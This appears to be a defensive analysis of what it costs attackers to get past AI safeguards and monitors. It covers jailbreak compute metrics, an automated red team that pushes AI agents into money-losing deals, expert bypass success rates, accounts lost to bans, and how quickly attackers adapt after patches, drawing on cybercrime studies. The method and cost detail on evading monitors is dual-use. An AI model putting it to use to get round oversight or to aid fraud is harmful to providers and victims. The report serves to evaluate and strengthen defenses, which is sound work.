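One summary of the curve is the computation needed to reach 50% risk, which is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) is at least 50%. It is infinite if the attack never reaches 50%. A second summary, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation used. It is higher when an attack succeeds early, and it can distinguish between attacks that never reach 50% risk. On one model, neither of two attacks reached 50%, but one had seven times the average efficiency of the other.

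Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attack methods on small models with downloadable weights, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. All three succeeded on every request against an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had safety training, so success rates would show no difference between them. But the number of operations they needed to reach 50% risk ranged from 9.2 trillion to 59.3 trillion.

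In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the cost of the most expensive attack 20-fold but the cost of the cheapest only 2.8-fold. A profit-seeking attacker would use the cheapest attack, so the 20-fold increase offers little protection against them.

In another comparison, which used one attack method, the ordinary version of Qwen3 4B was harder to break than a version with extra safety training when the attacker's budget was small, but easier to break when the budget was larger. An evaluator choosing between the two would therefore need to know the attacker's budget. For the safety-trained version, the computation needed to reach 50% risk also varied about fivefold between types of harm.

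Computation is a good common unit for comparing attacks, but it can make trivial differences look important. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attack that uses the least computation needs 23 trillion operations to reach 50% risk, and the one that uses the most needs 400 trillion. On a rented processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, even the 400 trillion operations would cost only a fifth of a cent. On models this small, the attacker's time would matter far more than the computing bill. The gap could become significant on a much larger model, which Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test.

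An evaluator may also be unable to run enough attempts to measure the whole curve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a measure, Budget@τ, that predicts from a small test how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate τ. Two attacks with similar success rates on the first attempt can need very different numbers of attempts to reach 90%, depending on how fast those rates rise.

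### A red team rewarded with money

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) measures what an attacker gains, rather than what it spends, as the earlier measures do. An automated attacker plays simple economic games against an AI agent, and its only feedback is the money it made. The program writes variations on the attacker's instructions, plays several games with each, keeps those with the highest average profit and repeats the process. It needs no list of known attacks and no judge to decide whether a message was harmful.

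In one game, two players divide 100 units, and each has a cost of 30. A deal therefore leaves 40 units of profit to share, and either player can refuse and end up with zero. Before the search, the attacker made 20 to 22 units per game on average, close to an even split. Afterward its average was:

| Target | Attacker's profit before | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
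| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

All six targets lost money on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. GPT-5.2's two results add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that it made a deal in only about 13 of its 20 games and did very badly in those. The attacker's profits also rose in an auction, a sale between a buyer and a seller, and a game about funding a public project. The attacker relied mostly on ordinary bargaining pressure, which a filter for known attacks might well classify as harmless.

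Wang and colleagues then had each target summarize its worst games as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. In the division game, the targets now averaged between 1.6 and 9.3 units against the same attacker, a large improvement but still less than the 20 units an even split would have given them. When the researchers let the attacker search again, most of the improved targets still did well, but a minority needed more rounds of training.

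This method has a serious gap when used to test a safety monitor, because the attacker's "profit" excludes the cost of the search. The attacker can play any number of games without paying for requests or losing an account. An evaluator could fix this by subtracting the cost of requests and lost accounts from the score. The automated attacker would then score higher by avoiding detection, and would drop methods that cost more than they bring in. The evaluator would still need a reliable way to put a value on each success. Games and simulated thefts from smart contracts provide that value automatically, but the value of a persuasive scam message depends on how the victims respond.

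### Labor, tools and lost accounts

In FAR.AI's test, 77% of the expert's candidates were reusable bypasses for Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An expert could therefore expect to succeed within two or three tries and spend very little on requests. But even one hour of work at $100 costs more than the $58 average for Grok, so labor would probably be the expert's largest expense. A metric that counts only requests can therefore greatly understate the cost of a skilled attack.

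The cost of an attack is sometimes better recorded in hours. Davies reports that the time his institute's experts needed to find a bypass rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. At $100 an hour, that is an increase from about $17 to $700. He also reports that finding a bypass took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Fraud is likely to be closer to ten minutes than to five hours, because providers have put most of their effort into preventing the worst harms.

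Tools are harder to price because an attacker can use them more than once. If he spends $20,000 on software that finds ten bypasses, it adds $2,000 to the cost of each. If he sells the software to 100 other people, the sales may cover its full cost. Most of the components in FAR.AI's toolkit came from public sources, which suggests that a low estimate should leave out the cost of tools. A high estimate can include the full cost of building them for one target.

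Sharing also changes how to interpret the average cost of a bypass. Suppose a bypass costs $14,200 on average and 100 people each spend $1,000 looking for one. Each has only about a 7% chance, but if their searches are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Anyone who succeeds can then sell the bypass to the others. The searchers lose money as a group if they can't earn back the $100,000, but the provider still faces a working bypass. For a model that attracts many attackers, an evaluator should compare the cost of a bypass with the attackers' combined spending.

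Lost accounts may cost more than all the requests. In the invented example of the $140 search, the attacker makes about 7,000 requests. With an account price of $6.20, the middle estimate from the previous section, the cost of replacing accounts depends on how often the provider bans him:

| Share of requests that lead to a ban | Accounts lost | Cost of the accounts | Total cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
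| 0% | 0 | $0 | $140 |
| 1% | 70 | $434 | $574 |
| 20% | 1,400 | $8,680 | $8,820 |

At a 20% ban rate, the search costs more than the $5,400 the fraudster would pay. The monitor can therefore deter him before he finds a bypass, even if it would perform poorly against the finished one. The evaluator should record detection rates separately for the search and for later use of the bypass. Failed attempts are likely to attract more attention than successful ones, so the rate during the search may well be higher.

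Bypasses also vary in what they give the attacker for his money. Some open up a whole category of misuse, while others work only for a narrow set of requests or only when an expert uses them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading bypasses by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use. Recording these grades alongside the cost would help an evaluator avoid treating a cheap but narrow bypass as equivalent to an expensive one that supports a whole business.

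### Output too poor to sell

A bypass may produce answers that are wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure how much quality an attacker loses. Judging dangerous answers requires expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions about biology and mathematics whose answers they already knew. They then used eight kinds of attack to get past the refusals and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model:

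jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the bypass) / original accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measured accuracy only on the questions that the model answered, so refusals didn't affect it. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others with similar success rates reduced it by up to 92%. An evaluator who counted every answer as a success would have missed this difference.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic argue that defenders can't rely on this loss. They tested 28 bypasses on Claude models, most of them developed by experienced red-teamers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when using maximum reasoning. With the adaptive attack that got past the classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

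The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the best attacks did little damage, and their largest losses came from older models such as Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might, so their figures are better for estimating what a skilled person would get. A careless one might do worse.

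Both teams mainly tested questions with short answers, and the loss may be larger on harder tasks. Across the Claude models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training lost 40% on average. The loss may therefore persist for complicated fraud or hacking, even on strong models.

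For a profit-seeking attacker, lower quality means lower revenue per request. Suppose that a request costs $1, that perfect output would bring in $6, and that revenue falls in proportion to accuracy. A 7.7% loss of accuracy reduces the margin from $5 to $4.54. If accounts cost $2 each, the break-even detection rate falls only from 71% to 69%. A 33.1% loss reduces the margin to about $3 and the break-even rate to 60%. With a 92% loss, the attacker loses money on every request even if the monitor catches nothing.

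An attacker with thin margins can tolerate a much smaller drop in quality. If perfect output brings in $1.02 and the request still costs $1, he loses money once quality falls by more than about 2%. This assumes that revenue falls in proportion to quality, which isn't always true. Clumsy wording may not matter in a scam message, whereas one mistake in a piece of software can make it worthless. The evaluator should therefore have the red team complete the whole task and count only output that a buyer would accept. For a given attacker, the evaluator should use the loss from the most profitable bypass he can get, since he has no reason to use an average one.

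FAR.AI checked whether answers were relevant and specific but not whether they were accurate, so some of its $58 bypasses may produce output that nobody would pay for.

### Bounties as prices

Some providers pay outsiders who report a bypass, and these bounties look like a market price for F. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal bypass of their safeguards against help with biological weapons. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these two companies are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a bypass. Their bounty programs cover output related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

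If someone collects a $25,000 bounty, the search for an attack probably cost them less than $25,000, or at least they expected it to. An unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence that the cost is higher, because skilled people may not know about the program, may not qualify or may doubt that the company will pay. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, complains that developers dispute how serious a finding is and don't guarantee to act on it. A researcher who sees only a 50% chance of being paid would value a $25,000 bounty at $12,500, which is less than FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models.

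A bounty also depends on what the buyer wants. Vauda cites a broker's $7 million offer for iPhone exploits, far above the $501 average bounty that Carlini and colleagues cite for a browser-extension flaw. Some of the gap reflects difficulty, but the broker's customers also want to use the exploits, whereas a company paying a bounty wants to fix the flaw.

The weapons bounties give almost no guidance on fraud, because a bypass that only helps write scam messages doesn't qualify. If a provider offered $25,000 for such a bypass, the fraudster with a $5,400 limit would make more by reporting it than by using it. But the operator who runs 100 accounts a day could expect $54,000 from the same bypass over 30 days, so he would use it rather than report it.

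## Estimating how quickly attackers adapt

The operator who could make $54,000 from a bypass in 30 days still has a business to run when the provider closes the bypass at the end of that period. His later earnings depend partly on his adaptation delay, the time between a defensive change and the point when his operation works again. An evaluator who leaves out this delay assumes either that the operator gives up immediately or that the change doesn't slow him down.

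How quickly an attacker adapts depends on what he has to change. If the provider bans his accounts, he only needs new ones. If it closes his bypass, he needs a different method, and if no method pays any longer, he needs a different business. Published estimates of the delay for online crime range from about an hour to about two years, largely because they measure different kinds of change.

### Replacing lost resources

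*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked online shops that sold counterfeit luxury goods. The shops attracted customers by manipulating Google's search results, so the researchers collected those results for eight months and found 7,484 shops. When a brand's lawyers seized a shop's web address, the researchers could see whether the same search results began to lead to a new shop.

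A new address cost a few dollars and took minutes to register. Seizing one in court cost 50 to 100 times as much, and a judge might take weeks to get to the case. One operation replaced a seized Abercrombie shop within 24 hours. The operators of a counterfeit Chanel shop had already moved their customers to a second address by the time the brand seized the first, so they lost no time.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a similar contest over "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022, police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023, they seized 11, including nine that had come back after the December seizures. The researchers checked the sites every week and followed the Telegram channels where operators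 announced their new addresses.

| Seizures | Sites seized | Sites that returned | Delay among those that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit shops, first law firm | 214 | 130 (61%) | 7 days on average |
| Counterfeit shops, second firm | 76 | 57 (75%) | 15 days on average |
| Booters, December 2022 | 48 | 25 (52%) | 19 hours (median) |
| Booters, May 2023 | 11 | 11 (100%) | 42 hours (median) |

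The median time between registering a new address and having a working site fell from eight hours in December to two hours in May, so the booter operators seem to have been better prepared. They still took longer overall, but some waited a few days to see what the police would do next, which suggests that part of the delay came from caution rather than work.

The same delay hurts an attacker more when the defender acts more often. The counterfeit shops in the first row had been open for about 63 days before the seizure. A shop that sells for 63 days and is then closed for seven is closed 10% of the time. If the lawyers had seized the shops every two weeks, the same seven-day delay would have kept them closed half the time.

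AI providers have published less about how quickly attackers recover. Anthropic doesn't say how long Alibaba took to switch to its second pool of accounts after the ban on the first. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so losing a whole day at the peak would have reduced its total of 151 million exchanges by about 2%. An attacker with a spare pool of accounts can probably recover in much less than a day.

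Anthropic found that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This shows that MiniMax could reorganize a large operation in a day. However, it was responding to a better product rather than a ban, and it still had its accounts, so the figure doesn't show how long it would have needed to replace lost ones.

When a provider bans accounts, an evaluator could reasonably assume no delay for an attacker who buys from a reseller network or keeps spare accounts, and a delay of a day or two for a small business that has to replace its accounts. A delay of one or two weeks is plausible for someone who waits to see whether the provider will ban more accounts.

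### Getting the revenue back

An attacker can be back online long before his income recovers. The booters seized in December 2022 had received a total of 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks later, their new addresses received about 5,000 a day. If income had fallen in proportion to visits, the owners would have been making 20% to 25% of what they made before.

DDoS attacks recovered better than the individual booters did, because customers could switch to other booters. Vu and colleagues measured attacks using two networks of decoy servers, alerts from a security company and the booters' own published totals. Attacks fell by 20–40% after the December seizures and recovered within about six weeks. That estimate of the fall may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The two largest booters had escaped both rounds of seizures, and new small ones made up much of the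 loss. The May seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, had found a similar pattern after earlier police action. They estimated how many attacks to expect from the existing trend and the time of year, then compared this with the number that decoy servers recorded:

| Event | Reduction in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its market for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
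| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

The longest reduction followed the closure of a marketplace, although the booters' own websites kept running. Operators had lost a place to find customers, which was harder to replace than a web address.

Spam also took much longer to recover when its operators lost their control servers, which were more valuable than an address. In November 2008, internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company whose customers ran several large spam botnets from its servers. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight and took months to return to its earlier level.

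An evaluator needs to distinguish one attacker's recovery from a ban from the recovery of the whole trade. An attacker's own recovery determines whether he has a reason to continue. To forecast how much abuse it will face, a provider needs to know how quickly the whole trade recovers, including through newcomers the ban never affected.

### Changing method

After the FBI's seizures in December 2018, the type of DDoS attack that the decoy servers could detect stopped growing. The booters' own attack totals began to rise again in March 2019. Collier and colleagues believe, based partly on separate research among booter users, that operators had switched to a type of attack the decoys couldn't detect. If so, operators took about three months to change methods, compared with about a day to move to a new web address. Nobody observed the switch directly, so three months is only a rough estimate.

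Allodi and colleagues found much slower change in attacks on software. Their data covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers to see whether both used the same flaw. The second attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only if it came more than about 800 days after the first. Even among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw).

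They explain this with a model in which an exploit loses its targets gradually as people update their software. If N computers exist and a share θ of them have the flaw at the start, the number still vulnerable after t days is

Nθe^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which people install the fix. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that it may take more than six months to fix 90% of vulnerable computers. At that rate, half of the targets are still vulnerable after about 54 days, and a quarter after 108. An attacker who already has a working exploit can therefore keep earning from it for a long time. The model predicts that he will wait longer if a new exploit is expensive and less long if it would reach many computers that the old one can't.

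The 800 days would be a very poor estimate of the adaptation delay for an AI monitor. These attackers had little reason to hurry, because their old exploits still worked on computers whose owners hadn't updated them. An AI provider can close a bypass on its own servers for every customer at once. The attacker's revenue from it then drops to zero, so he has to find a new method or stop.

The long wait is still useful evidence about attackers who face little pressure. Attackers may use the same method month after month because they haven't needed another, and a provider may wrongly conclude that they can't do anything else. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker likewise found that a botnet for manipulating search results changed little over time, and took this as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

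Mass attackers usually use only one flaw per software version, but in one case in Allodi and colleagues' data, they used two in the same version of Internet Explorer. The code for the second exploit was almost a copy of the first, so it cost almost nothing to develop. In the model, an attacker whose development costs fall to zero can add a new exploit at any time, even if it brings in few new victims.

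Cost may not fully explain the slow change. Allodi and colleagues couldn't identify individual attackers, and they acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern. They think this is unlikely because several sellers compete in the underground markets.

### Changing business

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 did not return. Two operators quit openly and tried to sell their websites and code or find freelance work, while the others left quietly. Telegram messages offered one booter's source code for sale in March 2023 and a programmer's services in May, about three and five months after the seizures. Nobody measured how long the operators took to find another income.

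A provider should also wait before concluding that an absent attacker has left for good. One booter that the FBI took down in December 2018 came back under a similar name the following March. A study that ended two months after the takedown would have counted it as permanently closed.

Attackers who already run several businesses can adapt more quickly. A counterfeiting operation might run shops for many brands, so it could send visitors to another brand's shop if seizures or supplier problems stopped sales of one. An evaluator should ask whether an attacker has to start a new business or can put more effort into one he already runs.

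### Does AI shorten the delay?

If attackers were slow because exploits were expensive to develop, cheaper AI should make them faster. Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers are getting faster, but most of it is counts of exploited flaws rather than measurements of how long attackers took to exploit them.

The number of software flaws that people find has grown much faster than the number that attackers exploit. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws by the time Cisco's Talos unit reported on the release. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited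 in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who thought AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them.

Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that software makers had already announced and fixed, and think attackers may be using AI to do this faster. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

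The amount of exploit code on the internet is a poor measure of how quickly attackers adapt. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. But the most common reason its researchers rejected a GitHub entry was that it contained no exploit code, so counting entries would overestimate the pace.

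The clearest example of AI helping attackers change methods faster comes from espionage. Anthropic describes a Russian group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its hacking tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents rebuilt the tool and retested it until it was no longer detected. This automated work that had slowed such groups down. Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild took, and says only that attackers could "in theory" now outpace defenders.

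The same automation could help criminals, but they would still lose accounts while testing new methods against an AI provider's monitor. AI could reduce their labor to almost nothing without changing the cost of replacing those accounts. An evaluator should therefore estimate the labor and the replacement cost separately, and test how much the conclusion changes if the labor takes a tenth of the time.

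### How often to patch

A provider can make adaptation unprofitable by closing each new bypass before the attacker has recovered his costs. Suppose that it does so every U days. The attacker needs τ days to recover each time and spends R on retooling. Once he is working again, he makes π a day. He therefore earns money for U − τ days, and adapting pays only if

(U − τ)π > R

With τ = 3 days, π = $100 and R = $500, a provider that patches every 14 days leaves him 11 days to earn $1,100. He makes $600 after paying for his retooling. If the provider patches every seven days, he earns only $400 and loses $100. The break-even interval is

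U* = τ + R/π

which is eight days in this example. It changes considerably with the attacker's circumstances:

| Attacker | Recovery delay | Retooling cost | Daily profit | Break-even interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 days | $500 | $100 | 8 days |
| Has a spare bypass ready | 0 days | $500 | $100 | 5 days |
| AI halves his time and costs | 1.5 days | $250 | $100 | 4 days |
| Shares the cost with nine others | 3 days | $50 | $100 | 3.5 days |
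| Runs ten times as many accounts | 3 days | $500 | $1,000 | 3.5 days |
| Needs a more expensive bypass | 3 days | $2,000 | $180 | 14 days |

The last row describes the fraudster from the earlier example. If he needs three days to recover, patching every two weeks is just enough to make him lose money.

Only patches that stop the attacker's current method count toward U. A provider may update its monitor every week and still leave a particular bypass open for months because nobody has noticed it. U therefore includes the time to discover the bypass as well as the time to fix it. In Wang and colleagues' counterfeiting study, Google took 13 to 32 days on average to put a warning label on hacked websites, and it labeled only a small share of the search results that led to counterfeit shops. At that speed, the $100-a-day attacker would make money even if Google eventually caught every site.

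An attacker can also profit from one long gap between patches, even when the average gap is short. If a provider usually patches every week but takes three weeks over a holiday, the attacker can wait for the holiday and make $1,300 after retooling costs. Attackers can't always predict such a gap, but the evaluator should still report the longest gap along with the average.

The calculation should use the attacker's daily profit after he returns. If his customers have left and his income has fallen from $100 to $25 a day, the break-even interval in the original example rises from eight days to 23. The calculation should also subtract what he could earn from other work during those days, as was done for the red team's budget.

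### Counting the attackers who never return

The median delay of 19 hours for the booters seized in December 2022 excludes the 23 that never returned. If we count those 23 as slower than all the booters that returned, the median for all 48 lies between the times of the two slowest to return. Those that returned took 66 hours on average, so some took much longer than 19. An evaluator who used 19 hours for every attacker would therefore greatly overestimate how quickly the group recovered.

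Survivors also distort comparisons between rounds. All 11 booters seized in May returned, but nine of them had already come back after an earlier seizure. Because the less committed operators had mostly left before the second round, the rise in the return rate from 52% to 100% doesn't show that operators in general became more determined. For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't assume that each new round of bans will drive out half of those who remain.

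Another problem is that providers see only the returning attackers they recognize. Someone who comes back with new accounts and a method the monitor misses looks the same as someone who has quit, so a provider could record a success when its defense has failed. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by watching where the search results led, which let them see the replacement shops without relying on the lawyers to find them.

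The simplest remedy is to report the share of attackers who returned within one day, one week, one month and three months, keeping those who haven't returned yet in the total. The evaluator can also give the median delay among those who returned. If the study lasts only a week, the evaluator should describe the rest as "not back within a week" rather than "deterred".

### Testing in rounds

A test that ends with the first defensive change can't measure adaptation. The evaluator should let the red team find a bypass and use it until the team's daily profit is fairly steady. The provider then makes one change, such as banning the team's accounts or closing the bypass, and the team decides whether and how to respond. Once the team has recovered its profit or given up, the provider makes the next change.

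The team shouldn't know when a change is coming, but it should be free to prepare for one. If real attackers keep spare accounts and bypasses, a team that can't will recover too slowly. The evaluator should charge the team for the spares when it buys them. The team also has to notice the change for itself, which can take time. Some customers' programs kept sending requests to seized booters for months, apparently because nobody had noticed that the attacks no longer worked.

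In each round, the evaluator records the time to the first success, the time until profit is steady again, the retooling cost and the new daily profit. The results might look like this invented example, in which the team made $100 a day before the first change:

| Defensive change | Recovery delay | Retooling cost | New daily profit | Result if the next change comes after 7 days | After 14 days |
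|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider bans all accounts | 1 day | $60 | $100 | $540 | $1,240 |
| Provider closes the bypass | 3 days | $500 | $100 | −$100 | $600 |
| Provider closes the second bypass | 2 days | $300 | $100 | $200 | $900 |
| Provider retrains the monitor | 6 days | $900 | $60 | −$840 | −$420 |

By the third change, the team has learned enough to profit despite weekly patches, which would have looked sufficient if the test had stopped after the second. An attacker who expects to learn may accept a $100 loss in one round to make $200 in the next, so an evaluator who applies the patching rule to each round separately can underestimate his persistence. Retraining the monitor sets him back much further than patching does, perhaps because it makes his earlier experience less useful.

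The evaluator should let a profit-seeking team quit. After recording the team's decision, the evaluator can pay the team to continue in order to learn how long recovery would have taken. The evaluator should report these later results separately, because a real attacker would have left.

The evaluator should run several teams and keep one as a comparison that faces no deliberate changes, because prices, models and ordinary traffic can all change during a long test and affect the results, as Christmas affected the DDoS figures. New teams should also join in the later rounds. If they recover as quickly as the experienced teams, the latest patch was probably easy to get around. If only the experienced teams recover quickly, learning is the more likely explanation.

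Even five teams provide limited evidence. If all five return after a ban, the share of similar attackers who would return could still be as low as about 55%, at 95% confidence. Rounds that test account replacement may need only a week or two. To test a change of method, the evaluator may have to wait months, or report only that the teams hadn't recovered when the test ended.

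## Finding choke points outside the model

A choke point is a link in the value chain where there are few suppliers and switching between them is difficult. Attackers recover slowly when they lose a supplier there. Spam took months to return to its earlier level after internet carriers cut off the hosting company McColo, while booter operators, who sell denial-of-service attacks, replaced their seized web addresses within a day or two. The AI provider may not control the best choke point, so an evaluator should look beyond the model and its monitor.

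### Mapping what the attacker needs

The evaluator starts by listing every resource the attacker needs, from access to a model to money he can spend. For each one, she counts the suppliers willing to deal with him and estimates what he would lose if his current supplier dropped him. She then finds out who could cut off the supply and how much that would harm honest users.

The attacker's loss from one cut-off is

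R + πτ + H

where R is the price of a replacement, π is his daily profit, τ is the number of days he is out of business, and H is any money the old supplier keeps. Suppose he makes $100 a day. If he loses a web address, he might spend $5 on a new one and miss a day's profit, for a total of $105. If he loses the bank account that takes his customers' card payments, he might need $500 and 14 days to get another, and the old bank might keep $1,000 of his money. That would cost him $2,900.

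If the attacker already had a second bank account, he would miss no days and lose only $1,500. An evaluator should therefore ask how many suppliers the attacker already uses, as well as how many exist.

### Following spam to the bank

Savage told ;login: that he was reading a history of the drug war when his group turned to the economics of online crime. He said attempts to reduce the supply of drugs had failed because the people behind them understood little about drug distribution. His group's 2011 paper *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al.) traced how spam makes money, from the link in a message to the bank that took the customer's payment.

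The researchers collected almost 970 million links from spam between August and October 2010. Most came from partners such as anti-spam companies, and the rest from botnet software running on the researchers' own machines. An automated browser visited enough of the advertised domains to account for 98% of the links. They then grouped the pages by similarity and kept the shops that sold drugs and herbal remedies, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. About 365 million links led to these shops, but only 45 affiliate programs were behind them.

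The researchers had to make purchases to identify the banks. They attempted 120, using a new prepaid Visa card for each, and the card issuer told them which bank had requested the money. The issuer authorized 76 orders, of which 56 went through to final payment, and all but seven of those 56 arrived. The only drugs the researchers bought were non-prescription remedies, and they bought software only if they already had a license for it. They paid no program more than $277.

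They could then compare the links in the chain:

| Link | Largest suppliers | Alternatives and cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars, which sell web addresses | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | About 900 registrars; less than $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | One company hosted over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers; from $30 a month |
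| Banks that take card payments for merchants | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Few willing banks; at least five days, often weeks, and money held back |

Registrars were also concentrated, but they were a less promising choke point because a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for less than a dollar. Levchenko and colleagues also identified 13 suppliers of the goods but found no clear bottleneck there.

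The 95% is a share of spam rather than sales, and the most heavily advertised programs don't necessarily sell the most. The researchers also assumed that every shop in a program used the same bank, and their purchases mostly confirmed this. Only one new bank appeared in another four months of orders, but few people were pressuring the banks at the time, so the programs had little reason to look for others.

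Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain types of payment to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases would be enough to update the blacklist faster than a program could find a new bank. American card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling. But an honest pharmacy that used a blacklisted bank would also lose its American customers.

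### When brand owners complained

The action that followed was narrower. According to Krebs on Security (2012), companies used data from test purchases to complain to Visa about the shops that infringed their trademarks. The card networks' contracts forbid merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the network warned the merchant's bank of a possible fine, and the bank investigated.

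In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured how complaints affected merchant accounts, which sellers use to take card payments. Over two years, they placed 429 successful orders with 40 programs that sold drugs or software, and they obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the program stopped using the merchant account within 30 days of the complaint.

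They also checked what happened the next time they ordered from a program that had stopped using an account:

| Next order | After 185 accounts with no complaint | After 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly made programs change banks, but they did much less to stop sales. Of the accounts that received a complaint, 21% were the last through which the researchers could buy anything, compared with 18% of the other accounts. Some of these programs may still have been selling to other customers, because programs had begun to turn away people they suspected of making test purchases.

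A program that found another bank could still lose the money its old bank was holding. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10% of sales for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a merchant could lose all of it when the bank closed the account. RX-Promotion, whose ledgers leaked, sold about $1.1 million a month in 2010 and made about $180,000 in profit. If all its sales had gone through one account, it could have lost roughly $330,000 to $670,000 this way, or two to four months' profit.

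Software sellers suffered most. From November 2011, one large software manufacturer complained about all the programs and then about each new account they opened, so even a bank that specialized in risky merchants had no reason to take the programs as customers. The program OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" and a week later reported, with some exaggeration, that all the software programs had closed. Two programs kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, because only the owner of a trademark could complain about its misuse. A Latvian bank that several programs used also failed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints were not the only cause of the disruption.

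Complaints against drug sellers were less persistent, and the sellers had more money to fight them. Many phoned new customers to confirm their orders, and a few asked for photo identification to keep out test buyers. Real buyers disliked these checks so much that one affiliate said customers were completing only about 10% of his orders. Programs also began to mislabel their payments as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with the wrong label rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% by mid-2012. Mislabeling put the new accounts at greater risk, because banks often close an account as soon as they discover it.

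McCoy and colleagues counted 30 banks, while the first study had found 13. They bought from more software and drug programs over a longer period, which explains part of the increase, but there were evidently more willing banks than the first study suggested. An evaluator who counts suppliers before anyone has put pressure on them will probably count too few.

### Domain names and PayPal accounts

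While preparing the Storm experiment, Savage's group had learned how easy it is to change registrars. GoDaddy began to suspend the domains they had bought from it after receiving complaints about them. The researchers moved to another registrar, which agreed, after a phone call of almost two hours, to let them continue.

Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, found that spammers could easily switch from one top-level domain to another. In December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require paper documents from anyone who wanted a .cn domain. The lowest price also rose to about $10, up from 10 to 15 cents during an earlier promotion. Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost at once, and by mid-January they were registering Russian .ru domains as fast as they had registered .cn domains. They had enough .cn domains in stock to keep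 using them for six weeks. The total volume of spam did not change.

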